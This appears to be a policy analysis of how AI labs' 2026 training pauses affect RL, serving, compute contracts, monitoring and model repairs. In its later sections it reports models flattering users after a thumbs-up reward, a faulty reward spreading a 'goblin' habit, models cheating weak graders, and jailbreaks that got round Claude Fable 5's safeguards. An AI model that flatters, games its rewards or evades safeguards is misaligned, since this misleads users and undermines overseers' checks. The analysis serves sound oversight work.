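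A lab can also run the frozen model on a stock of candidate tasks and remove those it always solves or always fails. Those tasks would have produced groups of rollouts with zero advantages, so removing them leaves more useful rollouts in every later training step. The selection goes out of date as the model improves. This kind of preparation is already a large part of the work. Barber and Denain, in an Epoch AI newsletter, cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year.

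Small RL runs help a lab choose how to conduct the large one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that performance in RL follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, gives the curve as:

- score = r₀ + (A − r₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here r₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how quickly the curve rises. Researchers fit the curve to the early part of a run and predict the rest, so they can compare training methods without running each to the end. The 2025 study checked one of these predictions on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all.

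A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies 400,000 chip-hours in about four hours. "Smaller-scale" training during a pause can therefore cover a great deal of research, including choosing the method for the paused run. This research has a limit, since a frontier run may be hundreds of times larger than the one that tested the prediction.

Engineers can also speed up the training cycle. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check at once. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* reports that this made whole training steps 1.13 to 2.02 times as fast on maths. At a speed-up of 1.5, a run with six weeks left would finish in four, which would make up for a two-week pause. A frontier lab probably uses such methods already, so it should expect a smaller gain.

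Analysing saved checkpoints helps when the lab is waiting for evidence about the model's behaviour. Researchers can run the same test on a series of checkpoints, find when an unwanted behaviour appeared, and restart training from an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before it went ahead with its largest RL run, so this analysis could have let it restart the run sooner. It helps less when the pause depends on repairs to the network.

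A lab can keep generating rollouts from the frozen model during a pause, but they suit only the first update after the restart. Each update makes the remaining rollouts more out of date, so a lab can't stockpile weeks of RL this way. It can, however, use them for fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats a run's rollouts, which labs typically discard, as a second record of what the model learned, alongside its weights. If the title's claim holds for frontier models, a lab with an archive of rollouts could pass on some of RL's gains through fine-tuning, and a pause limited to RL may not cover fine-tuning.

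Pretraining that continues during the pause prepares the next model. It doesn't help the paused run restart sooner, because that run already has its base model, the pretrained model on which post-training builds. To test how much pretraining affects results after RL, Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pretraining and then put each version through an identical RL run. The versions that predicted code better after the extra pretraining also scored higher after RL.

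### How large RL has become

Each rollout token takes 8N FLOP in total, compared with 6N for a pretraining token. RL therefore uses as many FLOP as pretraining when it reaches three-quarters as many tokens, or about 11 trillion for a model pretrained on 15 trillion. If pretraining also runs at 40% of peak speed, RL takes as much machine time as pretraining sooner, at about 6.4 trillion rollout tokens.

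Those are very large amounts of text for a model to write, and early RL training involved far less. RL was still a small fraction of the total training cost for OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

By February 2026, at least one developer had used more compute for post-training than went into pretraining the base model. Cursor reports this for Composer 1.5 in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), and says it scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1 on the same base model. Cursor attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to additional training and RL, though that figure includes further pretraining on code. Cursor specialises in programming, and it built Composer 2 and 2.5 on a free base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A lab that pretrains its own large general-purpose models has reason to divide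 its compute differently, so Cursor's figures show what is possible but not how OpenAI or Anthropic divide theirs.

Theory doesn't settle what share of compute RL should get either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and spent the rest of a fixed compute budget on RL. With small budgets, spending most of the compute on pretraining worked best, and the best share for RL grew with the budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies a much simplified mathematical model in which RL's best share first grows and then shrinks, and pretraining always gets the most compute.

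An outsider who hears that a lab has paused RL therefore can't tell what fraction of its training has stopped. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommends that researchers report their total RL compute and how they divide it between rollouts, updates and scoring. The same figures would make a pause announcement much easier to judge.

### How much capability RL adds

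Cursor's first two models come close to a direct test of what more RL adds, because they share a base model. The second, Composer 1.5, had 20 times as much RL. It scored 44.2 on the company's own programming benchmark, up from 38.0. Scores on public benchmarks also rose, from 56.9 to 65.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual and from 40.0 to 47.9 on Terminal-Bench. These gains are useful but modest for a twentyfold increase, and extra compute may not explain all of them, because Composer 1.5 also learned to summarise its own work when it ran out of room in its context window.

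The philosopher Toby Ord argues that such returns are poor in general. According to Epoch AI, he compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1. On a maths competition, 100 times as much RL raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model think 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. He estimates that RL would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the second gain. Epoch AI replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better methods have probably improved the returns since. The estimate therefore describes OpenAI's RL in 2024 and is weak evidence about a run in 2026.

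Another dispute is whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in many attempts should stay flat. On tasks held out from training, Cursor found that this share rose along with the average score. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a similar rise in the share of training tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts, and better accuracy on unseen tasks. Both companies were describing their own products. In the experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, extra pretraining sometimes raised the 16-attempt score more than using the same compute for RL did.

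According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months the company's gains came only from post-training and more RL. If that is right, a long RL pause during those months would have stopped nearly all visible progress in OpenAI's models, while a delay in pretraining would have changed little that customers could see.

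### Why RL pauses and pretraining delays bite at different times

RL comes late in a model's development, so a pause usually affects the next release. Because the lab already has the base model, customers may notice the delay within weeks or a few months. A broad pause can also stop the RL that a lab uses to repair models it has already released. A pause near the end of a run postpones a smaller improvement than one of the same length near the beginning. On the S-shaped curve with B set to 1, for example, a model makes half of its total gain by the time it has used C_mid, but needs three times that much compute to reach three-quarters.

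A delay in pretraining affects a model that is further from release. Suppose a lab moves the start of pretraining from 15 November to 1 January, and that pretraining takes three months, RL two and final testing one. The model then comes out at the start of July instead of mid-May, and customers see no difference until mid-May. During the delay, the lab can use the idle chips for more RL on its existing base model, so its current products may improve faster than planned.

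That substitution has limits, because RL depends on the model it starts from. In the 2025 scaling study, a larger model matched and then passed a smaller one while using a sixth of the RL compute. Cursor, which had put most of its compute into training on top of a borrowed base model, announced with Composer 2.5 that it was training a much larger model from scratch. A lab that keeps postponing pretraining can continue to improve its old base model with RL, but each gain will take more compute, and the lack of a new base model will hold back its releases long after news coverage of the delay has ended.

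## Why serving users continues during a pause

Customers could keep using the labs' existing products during every pause of 2026. A lab can delay a training run and finish it later, but if a customer's question isn't answered soon, the customer gives up or tries a competitor, and the lab can't recover that revenue. Serving is therefore the work that a partial pause is least likely to affect. The labs do a lot of it; OpenAI had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

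### How many chips the replies need

A rough calculation of the chips that a service of this kind needs rests on four assumptions:

- the service sends 3 billion replies a day
- each reply takes 1,000 tokens
- the model has 100 billion active parameters
- each chip sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about a tenth of an H800's peak speed

Inference takes about 2N FLOP per token, so the service needs 2 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ FLOP a day. That is 6.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, enough to keep about 70,000 chips running day and night. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost about $3.3 million a day.

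That figure is an average. Requests arrive at about 35,000 a second over the whole day, but the rate varies because people sleep and most users live in a few bands of time zones. If the busiest hour brings twice the average, the lab needs 140,000 chips or has to make users wait. In quiet hours, it can use the spare chips for jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as evaluations.

Only one of the four assumptions has a published figure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) put consumer prompts to OpenAI at more than 2.5 billion a day. At one reply per prompt, the number of chips needed falls to about 58,000. The prompt figure predates Astra, so 3 billion may well be too low for late 2026.

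The other assumptions affect the result more, and OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models or the average length of a reply. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers would raise the number of chips needed to 700,000. An agent that processes a million tokens on one programming task uses as much compute as 1,000 ordinary replies, so 3 million such tasks a day would double the load in the example.

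The example's figure of 70,000 chips is best read as a minimum for OpenAI, because Epoch AI's estimate of the company's capacity suggests a much heavier load. If OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 and used half of them for serving, serving occupied about 850,000, or twelve times as many as in the example. Longer replies, agents, business customers, images and spare capacity for busy hours could all help explain the gap.

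### Why a lab can't simply switch its models off

Many people depend on a model only through other companies' software, which sends it requests automatically, so shutting the model down would break those companies' products. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, and much of the company's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work.

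Contracts with large customers often also promise a level of availability. A promise of 99.9%, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A lab that misses the target usually owes the customer a credit, which it could afford, but losing the customer would cost it more. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers brought in roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

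A lab that stopped serving users would lose most of its income. Usage-based sales made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to the amended prospectus of 2 November, cited in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that rate, about $184 million a day, two weeks without serving would cost up to $2.6 billion, nearly 40 times the $67 million cost of leaving 100,000 training chips idle for the same period. The comparison is loose, because the revenue is Anthropic's and the cluster is the size of the one OpenAI used for Astra, but the gap is wide enough to allow for large errors.

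A lab also has to keep paying for chips during a pause. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that the company may pay under arrangements without a fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic would owe most of this money even if it used less compute. An earlier, confidential version of the prospectus listed at least $518 billion of spending, and Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of it or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

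*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) gives the terms of the five largest contracts with stated amounts. A week later, the amended prospectus raised the Google figure to about $121.3 billion.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases; more capacity from 2027 | Only on default |
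| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice, after first periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't correct it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't correct it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for such a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver |

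Tom's Hardware estimates that these five contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, published by Understanding AI, concludes that revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the spending. A company in that position can give up some research for a few weeks much more easily than it can give up sales.

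The contracts also outlast any of the year's pauses. Even the SpaceX agreement, the easiest of the five to leave, has a notice period more than six times as long as OpenAI's two-week RL pause. In May, SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), put Anthropic's payments at $1.25 billion a month. By October, the agreed rate at full delivery had risen to about $3.1 billion a month. A lab that stops training for a few weeks still pays for the chips, so it has a strong reason to use them for other work.

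Anthropic could survive a shutdown of its services for several weeks. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments, enough to cover the five contracts for about 15 months at their average rate. It could also withdraw a model it judged dangerous and move customers to older models. Labs keep serving users during a pause because stopping would cost far more than stopping training, and because none of the year's safety concerns led a lab to take its existing products offline.

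### How labs divide their compute

The most detailed figures for any frontier lab come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or at most 27% of the total.

Press accounts describe the other 73% differently. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia*, in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, includes training, research and service to free users in that share. Tom's Hardware separates out free users and estimates that their access to Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. With free users included, serving accounted for at most about a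 third of the compute.

Serving free users has been a small expense for Anthropic for some time. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reported in November 2025 that including this cost lowered the company's projected margin for the year only from 50% to 47%. OpenAI has a far larger consumer audience, so serving its free users probably costs a larger share of its revenue.

The 66% includes both training, which a pause would stop, and running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, which would continue, so counting all of it as training overestimates what a pause halts. Anthropic doesn't publish the split, but the staff's share is growing. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that its models "may imminently meet" its definition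 of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

Older estimates give different proportions. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending put about $5 billion into R&D compute and about $2 billion into inference. No equally detailed breakdown exists for a later year. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main figures from OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts: $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, with close to half of the costs paid to Microsoft. Microsoft's chips can serve customers or train models, so the payments don't show how much went to each.

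| Lab and period | Serving | Research, training and internal use | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 (Epoch AI) | About $2 billion | About $5 billion | About 29% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (Epoch AI) | Not given in dollars | Not given in dollars | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI) | About $2.7 billion | About $4.1 billion | About 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 (prospectus) | $1.02 billion | At least $1.20 billion | At most 44%, without free users |
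| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (prospectus) | $2.38 billion | At least $5.93 billion | At most 27%, without free users |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because the estimates for 2024 and 2025 draw on press reports and may treat free users differently. The two rows from the prospectus are comparable, and serving's share fell steeply between them, in a year when revenue grew 14-fold. The cost of serving more than doubled, but Anthropic's spending on research and training grew about fivefold.

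A shortage of compute also held the share down. Anthropic wrote that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". The 27% therefore reflects how much Anthropic chose to serve with the chips it had, which was less than customers wanted. The company treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the proportions can change from month to month.

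Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs reached $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Half of that was for short-term capacity, which costs Anthropic significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts. The company buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it ordered in advance, so serving may have regained some of its share over the summer.

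A pause that spared only serving would have idled at most roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. A pause limited to the final run of a frontier model would free much less. Denain and Wu's estimates put such runs at about 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending at three other companies. Applied to Anthropic's 66% R&D share, that comes to between 6% and 15% of all its compute. RL has grown since the OpenAI estimate, so the true share could be higher, but most of the machines would still be running other work.

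### Inference that a lab can stop

Labs use inference for more than serving users, and they can halt several of the other uses without customers noticing. OpenAI stopped some of the inference in its own research in the summer and again in September. A lab can block a researcher's agent from using a model while paying customers continue to use it.

It is useful to sort inference by who needs the output. Rollouts exist for an RL run, so they stop when the run stops. Evaluations, generated training data and internal coding agents serve the lab's staff, so halting them delays staff work. If a lab says it will pause "inference" without saying for whom, it could mean any of these, but it almost never means inference for customers.

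Labs would find it hard to stop serving users altogether, but they can fairly easily restrict service by turning away new customers, capping how much each one uses or withholding risky features. OpenAI withheld a risky feature when it limited Astra's most advanced cyber work to a small group. In September, OpenAI restricted service for a reason unrelated to safety.

### Where the freed chips go

Astra's release on 3 September brought OpenAI more demand than it could handle. On 9 September Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI called the demand "unprecedented" and warned that the company might have to pause new subscriptions to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, according to Business Today's *OpenAI pauses $200 Pro subscriptions*. By 11 September OpenAI had paused them. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) noted that OpenAI had expanded its available compute 9.5-fold since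 2023 but still did not have enough.

OpenAI gave priority to existing users. Current Pro subscribers kept their access, and new customers could still buy cheaper plans or use the application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* that European buyers faced a further limit, unrelated to chips, because OpenAI did not offer a European data zone for Astra.

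OpenAI closed sign-ups because it was short of chips for its customers, and the freeze did not slow its research. It is easy to confuse with a safety pause because, in the same week, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company could coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported both stories together under the label "double-pause".

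The timing of the freeze is also good evidence that a lab will refuse some revenue before it gives up a frontier run. OpenAI was turning away people willing to pay $200 a month while its largest RL run, restarted on 28 August, was in progress. Its September pause was still more than a week away. The evidence has limits, though, because OpenAI has not explained how it divided its chips that week, and some training clusters may be difficult to convert to serving users at short notice.

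A pause changes that choice because the training chips become available anyway. Under the assumptions of the serving example, a cluster of 100,000 chips could produce about 4.3 billion replies a day, more than the whole service in that example. OpenAI didn't publish where the chips went during the September pause, so it isn't known whether any were used to serve customers, though that was an obvious use for them.

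Labs have a strong financial incentive to keep serving users. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers. Extra customers might bring in less than this average, but while demand exceeds supply, a lab can expect to profit from serving them with the chips a pause frees. It can also use those chips to replace expensive short-term capacity, on which Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter. Világgazdaság argued on similar grounds that Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run need not be bad for shareholders, because slower development leaves more room to earn money from existing models.

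That delay coincides with a large increase in Anthropic's computing capacity. Microsoft's minimum payments begin in November 2026, and SpaceX expects to deliver its full capacity in December, while the next pretraining run will start in January at the earliest. Anthropic ordered much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, long before it decided on the delay. Unless deliveries are late, it will have more chips for customers, RL and experiments during the delay than it had before.

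### What monitoring adds

Some of the freed compute has to go to safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers, though the amount varies between workloads, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces.

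The percentage applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors in this way, which in August meant tool use by its more capable models. A lab that monitored every reply in the serving example this way would need about 14,000 more chips. OpenAI has not claimed to monitor ordinary chat this way.

In RL, the 20% overhead applies only to the rollouts, not to the updates. Generating rollouts accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic, so monitoring adds about 5% to the arithmetic of the whole run. It adds more to the machine time. If generation takes 57% of machine time, as in the earlier RL example, monitoring would add about 11%, or almost five days to a six-week run on the same machines. A lab can avoid the delay by adding chips, but that leaves fewer for other work. The lab will need the extra time or chips for as long as it keeps monitoring, even after the pause ends.

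### When serving feeds development

Serving doesn't change a model's weights, but it produces information that a lab can use to improve them. Users rephrase questions that the model misunderstood, reject code that doesn't work and abandon tasks when an agent gets stuck. Developers can turn these failures into new RL tasks, or use people's choices between answers to train the models that score rollouts. Privacy settings limit what the lab can use, and contracts with businesses usually keep their data out of training. The remaining data accumulates during a pause but doesn't affect the frontier model until training resumes, when the lab has a longer and more up-to-date list of the model's weaknesses.

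A lab that pauses training but keeps selling access may help its competitors catch up, because they can train their own models on its models' outputs. Asianet Newsable reports that some developers do this with Claude, and that Anthropic earns revenue from the practice but has been trying to limit it.

Revenue is the stronger link between serving users and developing models. Labs must book computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Sales pay for a growing share of that capacity. The article also notes that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while it raced to meet demand for Claude. Income earned during such a delay can pay for the chips that the postponed run will use.

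Revenue from serving users also depends on training new models. Models released in the six months to 30 September accounted for over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to the prospectus as quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*. Customers evidently move to new models quickly, and they can move to a competitor's just as quickly. A pause of a few weeks might even raise a lab's profits, since it frees chips for serving customers while the lab's newest models are still competitive. But a lab that went six months without a new model while its rivals kept releasing theirs would be relying on models at least six months old, and models that old now bring in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

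## Bug fixes and safety updates to released models

A lab that keeps its products online during a pause has to keep repairing them. Many repairs don't require training the released model. Those that do require training use the same methods as an upgrade, so a lab that exempts repairs from a pause may end up with a stronger model as well as a safer one.

### Five ways to repair a model

The table ranks repairs by how much training they need. Labs rarely publish how long fine-tuning and RL repairs take, so the table's times for those two are rough guesses.

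| Repair | Training needed | Main cost | Time to take effect | Would a pause limited to frontier training stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt or settings | None | Side effects on other behaviour | Hours to days | No |
| Roll back to an earlier version | None | Loss of the newer version's improvements | About a day | No |
| Retrain a separate misuse filter | A small model | More harmless requests blocked | Days to weeks | Usually not |
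| Fine-tune on corrective examples | A short run on the model itself | Writing examples and retesting | Days to weeks | Yes for a frontier model, unless the pause covers only RL |
| Run more RL | A longer run on the model itself | Designing rewards and retesting | Weeks or more | Yes for a frontier model, unless the pause covers only pretraining |

A system prompt is text that a lab places before every conversation. Adding a 50-token instruction would increase the computing load by at most 5% in the earlier serving example, where each reply takes 1,000 tokens. The larger risk is that the instruction has side effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one case. On 16 April 2026, the company told its coding agent to keep most final answers under 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers tested the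 prompt line by line on a wider set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. They removed the instruction four days after adding it.

The same investigation found two other faults, neither in the model's weights. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks, and took 34 days to reverse the change. A software bug also kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning during some sessions, which made it forgetful. That bug lasted 15 days, including more than a week spent finding the cause.

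Rolling back to an earlier version fixes a fault only if that version doesn't have it, and the rollback also removes any improvements made since.

A misuse filter, or classifier, is a smaller model that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Training one with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens would take about 67 chip-hours, or $135, under the assumptions of the earlier pretraining example. Anthropic retrained such a filter in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The US government responded to the report with export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests.

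Fine-tuning a model to make a small correction takes little computing. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, one pass through 100,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 135 chip-hours. The lab will spend far more on writing the examples and checking that the training hasn't disturbed other behaviour.

RL costs more, but a short run is still cheap for a frontier lab. The 60 steps in the earlier RL example take about 19,600 chip-hours, or $39,000, and would finish in 20 hours at 20 minutes a step. Choosing what to reward is harder than paying for the run, as OpenAI found with both of the faults described below.

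The wording of a pause can also affect fixes that need no training. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation and tool-using inference by its most capable models, so it could have delayed testing of a new prompt for an agent.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest public account of a repair. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training and often combined many small changes that staff had first tested separately.

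The April 2025 update changed how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added an RL reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

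The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

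The rollback removed the behaviour, but OpenAI had to return to training to produce an update that kept the intended improvements. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its core training techniques and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process. A pause in frontier training that weekend would have delayed only the better update, leaving both emergency measures available.

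### A repair that had to wait for the next model

A more recent fault was harder to undo because it had built up over several models. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Use of the word grew further with GPT-5.4, and staff then noticed that it was concentrated in an optional style called "Nerdy". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of "goblin".

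OpenAI staff compared RL outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. The mentions then spread to answers in other styles. Labs can reuse RL outputs as fine-tuning examples, and OpenAI found many creature words in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5.

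OpenAI retired the style in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it came out with the habit. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress the habit. Users could only get the full fix in a model trained after OpenAI had found the cause, so a long pause in training would have delayed it. The goblin habit does little harm, but a faulty reward could spread a dangerous habit in the same way.

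### Why repairs can't wait

A fault in a released model affects the public straight away, whereas a fault in an unreleased one mainly affects the lab, as long as the model stays contained. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model's behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* examined the update in response to a New York Times article about people whose mental state had deteriorated after talking to a chatbot.

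People also keep finding new ways to misuse a model after its release. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It is setting up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks day and night, and OpenAI has a similar rapid-response programme. If a lab stopped all repairs, it would have to either leave a known weakness open or take the product offline, as happened with Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

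Some reported weaknesses are less serious. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. But a lab often can't tell how serious a weakness is until it has investigated, so investigations have to continue during a pause.

This is a strong argument for exempting prompt changes, rollbacks and filters, which were enough for the urgent part of each repair described here. It is a weaker argument for exempting RL on a frontier model, because OpenAI and Anthropic contained these problems without it. Some faults will still need RL, because a filter can block a dangerous request but can't make an agent more honest about its own work, and a rollback doesn't help if every earlier version has the same fault.

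### Where a repair becomes an upgrade

Labs make repairs and upgrades with the same tools, and often with the same staff, data and infrastructure. The post-training that OpenAI described for GPT-4o can make a model more polite, more accurate or better at programming. A point release, a minor new version of an existing model, can therefore contain both repairs and upgrades.

Large releases also combine safety improvements with added capability. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also significantly better than Sol at finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them.

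An announcement that exempts repairs needs to distinguish them from upgrades. One option is to limit the training compute that each repair may use, but a lab could divide an upgrade into several updates that each stay under the limit. If the limit were 10% of the original training compute, five updates a year, the number that GPT-4o received, could add up to half of it. The limit also doesn't cover the experiments and data generation that make a short training run productive. And it could block a genuine repair, for instance if a lab had to repeat a large RL run after finding a faulty reward.

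Benchmark scores are closer to what a pause is meant to slow. A rule could allow an update only if the model's scores barely rise. But the lab would still choose the tests, and the model might improve at something the tests don't measure. OpenAI's evaluations missed a change in GPT-4o that users noticed within days. Some tests also can't show further progress because a model already has the top score. Astra, for example, scores 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

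Test settings can also affect the result. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code shows that one line in a prompt can change a score by 3% without any training. A lab could test an updated model at low reasoning effort, report no gain and then sell it at high effort. Conversely, fixing a bug that makes a model forgetful may raise its scores without making the model itself more capable.

A rule based on purpose would depend on why the lab did the work. Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule does this by exempting safety work. But the same work often serves more than one purpose. OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment partly to "more careful and consistent grading" during RL. A grader that a model can't fool discourages cheating and also teaches the model to solve the task properly. The lab could truthfully call this safety work while the model's programming scores rose.

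The easiest rule to check is that an update can't use a new base model, but this rule also allows the most progress. If SemiAnalysis is right about how long OpenAI kept building on GPT-4o's base, the rule would have classed 18 months of major advances as repairs. A lab can also continue pretraining an old base model and argue that it isn't new.

The repair method is a better starting point than any of these. A lab can change prompts, roll back versions and retrain filters without touching the frontier model's weights, so these repairs need little scrutiny during a pause. They can still make a product more useful, especially if the lab raises the reasoning effort, but they only draw on abilities the model already has. Fine-tuning and RL need a specific justification, including why a lighter repair would not work. Outsiders should then compare the updated model with the version in use when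 the pause began, because comparing it only with the last update would hide a series of small gains.

### Exempting safety work

The case for exempting risk prevention from a pause is that stopping it would waste the time the pause is meant to provide. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants capabilities to advance more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Some risk prevention has to use the frontier model itself, because researchers can't assume that a behaviour they find in a weaker model will appear in a stronger one, or that a correction will carry over.

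Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work under its 14-day rule. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could make that distinction, but according to the blog he didn't say that anyone would check the 14 days or log which jobs used the new model.

The objection is sound, but it is an argument for keeping records, not for dropping the exemption. For each exempt job that trains or uses a frontier model, a useful record would give:

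- the fault or risk that prompted the job, with evidence dated before it began
- the model version at the start and, for a training job, the version it produced
- the method, the compute used, and any changes to data or rewards
- safety and capability scores before and after any training, on tests chosen in advance and with the same settings
- where the resulting weights, data and code went afterwards

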